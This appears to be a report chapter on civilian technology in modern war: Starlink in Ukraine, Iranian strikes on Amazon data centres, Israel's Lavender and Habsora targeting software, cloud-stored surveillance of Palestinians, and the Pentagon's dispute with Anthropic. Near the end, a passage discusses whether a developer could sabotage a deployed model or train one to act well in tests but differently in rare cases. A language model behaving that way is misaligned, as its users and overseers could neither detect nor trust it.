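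Russian units used Starlink too. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in February 2024 that these units were getting terminals through traders in other countries, although SpaceX did not sell to Russia. By early 2026 Russia was also fitting terminals to attack drones so that operators could steer them by live video from far away. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government then agreed on a register of approved terminals, and that February SpaceX blocked all other terminals in Ukraine. Russian units lost much of their connection within days.

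The episode is strong evidence that civilian infrastructure can become part of a weapon. A terminal on an attack drone helps guide the drone to its target, just as a military radio would. The episode also weakens the argument that suppliers can't control how customers use their products. For about two years, Russian troops had used a service whose owner could locate every active terminal. Blocking the Russian terminals earlier would have been difficult, because Ukrainian soldiers had bought many of their own terminals privately and SpaceX could not always tell the two armies apart near the front. The register solved that problem, but SpaceX needed the Ukrainian government's help to use it.

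Privacy International's *The new space race is already a war race* accepts that military use of satellites is not new, but argues that their "scale, centrality, and their proliferation" are. The military use of Starlink supports this argument, since no earlier army relied so heavily on a network that also serves fishing boats and remote schools. Russia told the United Nations in October 2022 that it might treat such commercial satellites as legitimate targets.

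### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone exploded near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. The attacks disrupted banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing app, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. This was apparently the first time a state had bombed a large commercial cloud provider's data centres.

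Cloud companies protect customers against breakdowns by dividing each region into several zones with separate buildings and power supplies. If one zone fails, a customer's programs can continue in another. This protection depends on fires and power cuts rarely affecting two zones at once, but an enemy can choose to hit several together. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates.

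Iran's Fars news agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, said the Bahrain attack was meant to find out what role data centres played in enemy military and intelligence work. Iranian media later published a list of possible targets that included offices and data centres of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. PAX and Privacy International profile all seven companies.

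The sixth finding is that civilian infrastructure has become both a weapon and a target. The attacks prove that it has become a target, but not that it had become a weapon, because there is no public evidence that the data centres did any work for American forces. Pentagon rules generally require cloud providers to keep military data in the United States or on US military premises unless an official approves an exception. Gulf governments may have used the centres for their own forces, but Amazon does not publish a list of customers by building.

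### When may an army attack a data centre?

International humanitarian law protects a data centre as a civilian object unless its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This wording comes from the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the rule binds both as customary law.

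A building that runs targeting software for an ongoing war would very probably meet the first condition. The case is much weaker for one that runs an army's payroll. Who owns the building makes no difference. Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon do not make every Amazon data centre a military target, just as selling trucks to an army does not make all of a car maker's factories military targets. An attacker therefore needs information about the particular site and cannot lawfully use a list of companies as a list of targets.

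The second condition is hard to meet. If the targeting software can move to another cloud zone within seconds, destroying one building may do little to hinder the army. An attacker would need good reason to believe that the military work could not move, or would have to disable the other zones as well, which would cause greater harm to civilians.

Even if a data centre meets both conditions, the attacker still has to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including the staff inside and people who would die if a hospital lost its records during an emergency. Lawyers disagree about how indirect an effect a commander has to consider, and about whether lost wages or a week without banking count at all. The attacker must also take feasible precautions. For example, the attacker should cut a cable instead of bombing the building if that would stop the military work as effectively with less danger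 to civilians.

Iran has not published the evidence it had about the Gulf sites, so outsiders cannot reach a final judgement on the strikes. But if Fars was right that the Bahrain attack was meant to investigate the site, the attack was almost certainly unlawful, because an attacker has to verify that a site is a military target before striking it.

The protocol also requires governments that put military work in commercial data centres to keep military objectives away from civilians and civilian property as far as feasible. In a cloud region, an army's software may run in the same building that stores a hospital's records, and the hospital cannot find out. Governments could reduce the danger by using separate buildings for military work, as the United States already does for much of its classified computing, but they would lose some of the savings that made the commercial cloud attractive.

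## Press investigations and leaked documents on Israel's use of AI and cloud services

The most detailed public accounts of an army using targeting software together with commercial cloud services come from the war in Gaza. The war began after Hamas and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted some 240 on 7 October 2023. Much of what outsiders know about the software comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, whose reporters interviewed intelligence officers on condition of anonymity. The Guardian worked with them on later investigations, which also drew on leaked files. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes many of the claims.

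The reporting is mainly relevant to two of PAX and Privacy International's findings: that advisory software has removed meaningful human control, and that the same technologies drive mass surveillance. It also covers how officers used the software, which contract records cannot show.

### Habsora

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other structures as targets. According to the IDF (2024), it combines intelligence from separate databases and points an analyst to objects that may be linked to an armed group. The IDF first used it in an operation in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Israeli Military's Use of Digital Tools in Gaza* (2024) lists the types of target that press accounts connect with the system: military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the army reportedly attacked to make the population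 pressure Hamas.

Aviv Kochavi, who headed the IDF until January 2023, told an Israeli newspaper that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 a new system, Habsora, produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, or about 350 a day, leaving out a week-long truce. At 100 targets a day, Habsora could have supplied fewer than a third of them. Unless the system had become much faster, the others must have come from older lists, troops on the ground or other tools.

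Longreads' *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), an extract from the first +972 investigation, takes its title from a former intelligence officer's description of the work. Another source said the army knew exactly how many civilians it was likely to kill in each home. The IDF says an analyst must examine every suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target before an operational commander decides whether to strike. Both sides agree that the software proposes buildings and people approve them, but they disagree about how carefully people did so.

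### Lavender

In +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), six intelligence officers who had served in the war described how the army used the system of that name. They said it analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

Developers first gave the program data on known members. It found traits these people shared and then looked for the same traits in everybody else. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had proposed such a "target machine" in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of suspicious traits included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses, as many civilians do in a war.

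Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or another tool built on the same technology, uses *positive-unlabelled learning*. The developers have confirmed examples of militants but no confirmed civilians, only a large remainder that contains both. In a simple version of the method, the model estimates how likely a person with certain characteristics is to be on the list of known militants, and the developers then correct for the militants missing from it:

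chance of being a militant = chance of being on the known list ÷ share of all militants who are on the list

If the army's list contains half of all militants, someone with an estimated 20 per cent chance of being on it has a 40 per cent chance of being a militant. This calculation holds only if the known militants resemble the unknown ones. That is doubtful, because a senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, and these were the people the army now wanted to find. How the army dealt with this is not public.

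Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names, while Israel put Hamas's prewar fighting force at roughly 30,000. B.'s account suggests that the list was this long because the army defined fighters broadly, rather than because the program had found nearly all of them. He said that when targets ran short, officers lowered the threshold, and that the program at times marked police and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers from the start.

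#### What "90 per cent accurate" meant

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and concluded that 90 per cent had a link to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the program's results without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, the number of people it wrongly marked would be:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

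That is less than 0.2 per cent of Gaza's population. Because militants are a small minority, a program can classify nearly everyone correctly and still produce a target list on which one in ten people is not a militant.

The sample size is a minor problem. With 300 names, the true error rate would probably lie between 7 and 13 per cent. The changing threshold matters more, since the error rate at one threshold is a poor guide to the error rate among the weaker matches included at a lower one. The result also depends on what the staff counted as correct. If they accepted a link to Hamas's civilian administration as sufficient, they would have counted some of the mistakes that the sources describe as correct identifications.

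#### The military's denial

In April 2024, the IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It denied having a list of people approved for attack, and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF adds that an entry in the database is never enough to make someone a target.

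The IDF's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a system that learns from known militants and ranks other people by their similarity to them, and said it had helped find Hamas missile commanders in 2021. He stressed that people still made the decisions. He did not name Lavender and may have meant a different program, but the IDF's denial covered every such program.

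### From a name to an air strike

For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only compulsory check on the identification was whether the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. An officer could usually tell from a recording of the target's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and felt that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The check could not catch a civilian man the program had marked by mistake. B. said the most common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

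The officers then entered the approved names into tracking programs. One of them, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people's phones and alerted an officer when a target entered his family's house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. It also warns that mobile phone data cannot reliably show whether a particular person is in a particular building. Tracking someone did not require a decision by a senior commander. One source said that he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

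An officer then had to choose a bomb and consider the civilians in the house. According to the sources, the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save more expensive ones. It allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. Software estimated how many people were at home, but the sources called its estimates inaccurate, which conflicts with the earlier source's claim that the army knew the number exactly. Sometimes nobody checked again before the strike, and the bomb fell after the target had left.

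The IDF says that it weighs the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for each strike, and that a clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. American intelligence estimated in December 2023 that about 45 per cent of the air-dropped munitions were unguided, so the second statement may be narrowly true without contradicting what the officers described. In December 2024, *The New York Times* independently supported the account of casualty limits, reporting that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The IDF acknowledged to the paper that it had changed its rules after 7 October but said they were lawful.

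It is uncertain how long the army worked this way. General approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks into the war, but one source said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said the army added everyone on Lavender's list to the tracking programs a few weeks later, around the time of the ground invasion. UN figures show that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families that lost several members. These deaths are consistent with a practice of bombing homes, but they do not show how many targets came from Lavender.

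### The people who set the rules

PAX and Privacy International note that a human chain of command directed these systems. This is an important qualification to +972's summary, which attributes thousands of deaths to "the AI program's decisions". Commanders decided that every member of an armed wing was a target, that officers could bomb him at home and that the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians were acceptable. The earlier rules reserved attacks on homes for senior figures, which would have ruled out such attacks on nearly everyone on Lavender's list.

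The software still mattered because Lavender and the tracking programs made the new policy workable. Before the war, an officer who wanted to target one person had to confirm his rank, address and movements from several sources, which was feasible for a few dozen commanders but not for tens of thousands of junior members. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), which compares the press account with the IDF's, quotes two critics, Renic and Schwarz, who say that such systems are meant to expand the number of targets rather than refine how they are selected.

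Some of the officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical program more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and another source thought it unreasonable to spend scarce analysts' time on junior militants in wartime. B.'s argument has some force if the alternative is an angry soldier acting alone, but an analyst who checks the program's reasons would be a better comparison. If the officers' accounts are accurate, humans had little more than nominal control over these strikes for several weeks. The accounts support PAX and Privacy International's fourth finding for that period, though control weakened as much because of an order to stop checking as because of the machine's speed.

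No public evidence shows that any of the seventeen profiled companies built Habsora or Lavender. Palantir, which agreed a partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024, has denied any connection with either. The documented role of technology companies is mostly to supply storage and general AI services, on which intelligence units can run their own programs.

### Microsoft and the recordings of Palestinians' calls

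Israel controls much of the Palestinian telecoms network, and Unit 8200 has long intercepted calls on it. The unit once had to choose in advance whose conversations to record. The Guardian's *A million calls an hour*, from August 2025, describes how the unit overcame that limit by renting storage from Microsoft. Abraham (2025) wrote +972's version of the same investigation, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft files and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence.

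In late 2021 Sariel visited Microsoft's headquarters to discuss moving secret intelligence to Azure, the company's cloud. The unit planned to transfer up to 70 per cent of its data over time. Engineers on both sides designed a separate, specially secured area, and the system for storing calls began working in 2022. Officers could now listen to earlier calls by someone who had only just attracted their attention. They usually kept recordings for about a month.

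Microsoft says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined the meeting for ten minutes and that nobody discussed the content of the data. According to an internal record of the meeting, Nadella suggested that the unit begin with certain workloads and move gradually towards the 70 per cent. This record is good evidence that he supported the move, but not that he knew about the phone calls. Other files suggest that Microsoft engineers understood the data would include audio.

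By July 2025 Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which the Guardian converts into about 200 million hours of audio. The unit's internal slogan was "a million calls an hour". If it really recorded that many day and night, and the average call lasted two minutes, a month of recordings would come to:

1,000,000 × 24 × 30 × 2 ÷ 60 = 24 million hours

That is about an eighth of the Guardian's figure. Either the unit kept many calls much longer than a month or most of the data was something else. The Guardian says some of it may have belonged to other military units.

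Three sources from Unit 8200 said the stored calls had helped to prepare air strikes. According to one, officers planning a strike in a crowded area listened to calls by people nearby. That could help them find a target, but also judge how many civilians were in danger. Other sources described the calls as material for blackmailing people or finding a reason to arrest them. Several said the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

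#### Two reviews with different results

Early in 2025 the Guardian and the Associated Press published leaked figures on the IDF's growing use of Microsoft's services. The Associated Press found that the IDF's use of AI models through Microsoft in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as in the week before the Hamas attack. Microsoft (2025) replied in May that a first review, by its own staff and an outside firm, had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It said the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

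Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. These limits do not explain why the review missed the calls, which were on Microsoft's cloud. The company began a new review on 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's article, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" for a unit of the defence ministry. The services included cloud storage and AI. *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's extract from the Guardian's report, quotes the message. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), a Reuters story, describes the evidence behind the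 decision as preliminary. Smith said that the reviewers had relied on Microsoft's business records and had not read the customer's data. The records showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. The first review could presumably have consulted such records too.

The IDF responded to the August article by saying that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Microsoft had said in May that it supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services, and its decision to switch some of them off in September also undermines the IDF's response.

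The practical effect was smaller than the publicity suggested. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud next. Neither Amazon nor the IDF commented. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft was still supplying the ministry with other products.

#### Complaints and new controls

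In Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), several rights groups urged Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to serious abuses. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Microsoft because its European headquarters are there. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* reports the council's allegation that the data processing facilitated war crimes and genocide. EU data protection law can cover Palestinians because it applies to companies' activities in the EU, wherever the people concerned live.

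Fialkov (2026) reported in Hebrew, in *Because of the IDF Surveillance Storm*, that the outside inquiry had ended by June 2026. Microsoft then announced stricter human rights checks on contracts with security agencies worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to Adelson (2026) in *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200*.

On 7 December 2026, i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported a complaint by two advocacy groups, who say a whistleblower's evidence links data at Microsoft's Dutch site to an Israeli government app that Palestinians use. The same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning that its contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

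### Project Nimbus

A move from Microsoft to Amazon would matter because Israel has different terms with Amazon. In 2021 Amazon and Google won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about USD 1.2 billion to provide cloud services to Israeli government bodies, including the defence establishment. The companies built data centres inside Israel so that the government's data would stay under Israeli law. The contract's first term is seven years, and the government can extend it to as many as 23.

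Google says that Nimbus is for ordinary ministries, which must follow its terms of service, and that the work is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Amazon says little except that it respects its customers' privacy and cannot see what they run on its cloud.

Reporters have found several documents that seem inconsistent with Google's description. In April 2024 *Time* published details of a draft contract under which Google would charge the defence ministry for consulting. According to the draft, the ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. *The Intercept* reported that the Nimbus rules require two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, to buy any cloud services they need from Google and Amazon. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* described internal Google documents showing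 that, in the weeks after the Hamas attack, staff pressed for the IDF to get more access to AI tools. One employee warned that the military might otherwise turn to Amazon.

Gaby Portnoy, then head of Israel's cyber directorate, said in 2024 that the Nimbus cloud was making "phenomenal things" happen in battle. That July, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the IDF's central computing unit, told a conference that the army had turned to commercial clouds when the ground invasion overloaded its own systems. Her slides showed the logos of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and she valued the AI services as well as the storage. These public statements leave little doubt that the IDF used commercial clouds in the war, but neither official said that a particular strike depended on them. Google's carefully limited wording may still be accurate if the military kept its weapons and intelligence software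 elsewhere.

In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call published terms of the Nimbus contract from leaked Israeli finance ministry documents. The contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if a government body breaks the companies' usual terms of service. Microsoft, which had lost the competition for Nimbus, was not bound by this restriction when it disabled services for Unit 8200. If Amazon discovered the same use under Nimbus, it might have to tolerate it or break its contract.

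Another leaked term covers foreign court orders for a customer's data, which may also forbid the cloud company to tell the customer. According to the documents, the company would alert Israel to such an order by paying it a sum in shekels that matches the telephone code of the country where the order was issued, such as 3,900 for Italy (+39). Google and Amazon deny evading any legal obligation, and Israel's finance ministry rejected the suggestion that it makes companies break the law. There is no public evidence that either company ever sent such a payment.

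### Faces and phones

*The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that the IDF was using facial recognition in Gaza without residents' knowledge or consent. Cameras at checkpoints photographed people fleeing south, and software from the Israeli company Corsight compared the photos with images of wanted people. Officers also uploaded pictures of known suspects to Google Photos, a consumer service, and searched it for the same faces. Ynetnews noted that three unnamed Israeli intelligence officials had confirmed the use of facial recognition to the *Times*.

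In one case, in November 2023, soldiers picked the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd at a checkpoint and held him for two days before releasing him. Officers told the *Times* that the technology had at times flagged civilians by mistake. Google replied that Google Photos is free to the public and does not provide the identities of unknown people. That is correct, but a user who uploads a labelled picture of a suspect has already supplied the identity.

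Other surveillance data became public by accident. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found figures on population, troop positions and attacks for 620 blocks of Gaza in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website. The data resembled a map that officers had shown journalists in October 2023, which used the signals of more than a million phones to estimate how many residents had left each area. The population figures were consistent with a census about ten years old. A commander who relied on those figures, or on phone signals when phones had no power or reception, could wrongly conclude that an area was almost empty.

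In February 2026, *The Washington Post* reported on a former Google employee's complaint to the US financial regulator, which alleges more direct technical help. According to the complaint, in July 2024 Google helped a worker at CloudEx, which it describes as an IDF contractor, who wanted the Gemini model to recognise drones, soldiers and vehicles more reliably in aerial video. The request reportedly came from an Israeli military email address. Google says that its help desk answered a general question with standard information, and that the account spent less than a few hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for meaningful use. Such low spending makes a large operational system unlikely but does not rule out a trial.

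### What supports each claim

| Claim | Best public support | Answer or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Habsora suggests structures to analysts | On the record: IDF | How carefully analysts checked |
| The IDF had software that ranked people by similarity to militants | On the record: an officer's lecture | The IDF denies using AI to predict who is a militant |
| The IDF used commercial clouds during the war | On the record: Dembinsky and Microsoft | Which operations used them |
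| Microsoft found signs of the reported surveillance and disabled services | On the record: Microsoft | It did not inspect the stored data |
| Nimbus bars suspension of service | Leaked files | The companies deny evading the law |
| Azure held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands | Leaked files | How much of it was phone calls |
| Lavender marked 37,000 people, with about 20 seconds of review each | Anonymous officers | The IDF denies it |
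| Stored calls helped to prepare air strikes | Anonymous officers | No strike has been tied publicly to a particular recording |
| Officers used Google Photos to identify people in Gaza | Anonymous officials | How often, and with what error rate |

The Lavender sources' anonymous testimony carries some weight because they described their own conduct in detail, in terms that could expose them to prosecution, and some of them defended it. But the figure of 20 seconds comes from a single officer and may not describe other target rooms. The Lavender and Azure investigations also come largely from the same reporter, Yuval Abraham, so they are not fully independent of each other, although they appeared in several publications. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, but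 cautions that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. The IDF could settle many of the disputed points by letting independent investigators examine its approval logs.

### The dispute over the word "genocide"

PAX and Privacy International call Israel's campaign in Gaza a genocide. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or committing certain other acts against them, with the intent to destroy the group as such, in whole or in part. This intent distinguishes genocide from other crimes that may kill as many people.

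In September 2025 a commission of inquiry appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had carried out four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, and it inferred intent from statements by Israeli leaders and from the conduct of the war, including restrictions on food and medicine. The commission consists of independent experts and is not a court. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has declined to call the war a genocide and leaves that decision to judges.

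South Africa brought a case against Israel before the International Court of Justice in December 2023. The next month the court found that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection under the Genocide Convention, and it ordered Israel to take all measures in its power to prevent acts of genocide. Joan Donoghue, then the court's president, later explained that the court had not found the accusation of genocide itself plausible. By early December 2026 the court had not given its final judgment.

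Israel calls the accusation false and the commission biased. It says that it is fighting Hamas and not the Palestinian people, that Hamas hides among civilians, and that the IDF warns residents before attacks and has let in aid.

The evidence about targeting software could support either side. A program that ranks people by their suspected membership of an armed group suggests an effort to find fighters, as Israel maintains. South Africa could answer that commanders knowingly accepted a high error rate and up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. That might show unlawful disregard for civilian life without proving an intent to destroy Palestinians as a group. Orders and internal messages explaining why commanders accepted those risks would be far more useful to the judges than the software's error rate.

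## Generative AI in US military operations and the dispute with Anthropic

Generative AI produces text, code or images on request. The most useful kind for a military staff is the large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok or Anthropic's Claude. American forces reportedly used Claude in two operations in early 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over what the military could do with it. Emails, contract terms and sworn statements that would normally have stayed secret became public when the dispute went to court.

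### What a language model does in a headquarters

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, calculating which piece is likely to come next. It has no access to yesterday's intelligence unless someone supplies it, so military systems combine it with a search program. If an officer asks which air-defence units near a port have moved in the past week, the search program finds the relevant reports and adds them to the question, and the model writes a summary, ideally with references. A planner can ask for three ways to supply a brigade after the loss of a bridge, a comparison of them and a draft order in the army's standard format. If the model can also use other programs, it can work as an *agent*, carrying out a series of steps without a new request for each.

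A model can also rank options, including targets. Its rankings are less transparent than those a conventional algorithm calculates from distance, fuel and flight time, because they depend on patterns in the training data and sometimes on how the officer phrased the request. Language models also make false statements in the same confident style as true ones. An officer can check a summary against the original reports, but this uses some of the time the model was meant to save.

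A model is a large file of numbers, so its developer can deliver a copy to a secret network. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies this way. Amazon's secret data centres run the copy, and Palantir's software connects it to the customer's documents and provides the interface officers use. This made Claude available to users of the Maven Smart System. Amazon and Palantir stand between Anthropic and these officers, and Anthropic cannot see what the officers ask.

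### From pilot contracts to classified networks

By July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, each worth up to USD 200 million over two years of trial projects. The full amount would have brought Anthropic about USD 100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of its annualised revenue of roughly USD 14 billion in February 2026.

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. It started with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later added models from xAI and OpenAI. The Pentagon says more than 1.3 million people had used the site by May 2026. That is far more than the number of accounts on the Maven Smart System, but the count includes anyone who tried the site once, and much of the use is probably ordinary office work.

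Claude was on classified networks before its competitors. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use technology from several other suppliers on these networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, but not Anthropic. The agreements made the Pentagon less dependent on any one developer and reduced the influence a developer could gain by refusing a particular use.

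### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest public account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. Anthropic was a willing military supplier and had provided Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew of these prohibitions when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

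In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made a similar clause compulsory in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, but did not rule out using better models later. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move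 to another supplier.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two restrictions would not have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do.

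But "all lawful uses" includes more than Parnell's statement suggests. American law lets agencies buy personal data from brokers. An agency could lawfully buy location records and use Claude to work out where thousands of people live, work and worship. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* cites a report that Anthropic believed the government wanted to analyse data on Americans in bulk. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, though it requires a senior review for some types. Both uses that Anthropic refused could therefore be lawful in some form, and the two sides were arguing about who would decide whether to allow them.

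The Pentagon had a reasonable argument against Anthropic's restrictions. Elected politicians and the officers under them are responsible for military decisions, and a commander can't plan around a supplier's private interpretation of a contract. According to Scientific American, a senior official told Axios that the restrictions left a considerable grey area and were unworkable. Michael said in a sworn statement that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic had expected the military to call in real time for permission to make an exception. An officer facing an attack could not wait for that permission. Amodei replied publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

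Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of the limits as a clear sign that it is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on weapons. The documents show only that the Pentagon refused to accept safeguards from a supplier, while its own directive stayed in force.

### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. If the company refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they cannot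 do without it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon, a Pentagon contractor, from renting servers to Anthropic for any purpose.

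The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, directly or through another contractor. Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label is more typically used against companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

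Talks continued anyway. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic in an internal memo as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. The email is among the strongest evidence for Anthropic's claim that the designation was a punishment. Michael could answer that he was willing to work with the company once it accepted his terms, but signing would not make a company that might sabotage its software any less dangerous.

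### Could Anthropic have sabotaged Claude?

Michael's four-page memo is the government's main justification. It describes a model as a black box that might contain hidden biases or back doors and warns that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. It also mentions "drift", a gradual loss of quality as the supplier adds new data.

Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed copy of Claude does not change, and that the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the questions officers ask. The government did not rebut this evidence. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to deliver a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before they approve it. The same limits gave Anthropic little chance of enforcing its two restrictions, because it couldn't see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden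 use.

Delivery of a new model is the weakest point in this defence. A developer could in principle train a model to behave well in tests but differently in rare situations, and no method reliably finds such hidden behaviour. Yet the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other supplier's model. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company's conduct in the press had made it untrustworthy, and at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government argued that the company might withdraw its technology at any time because of its "ideological" views. At the same time, the administration was working out how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, against cyber threats.

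### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two places because Hegseth had used two similar laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. The older law, which Congress passed with foreign suppliers in mind, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company with no link to a hostile state.

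| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
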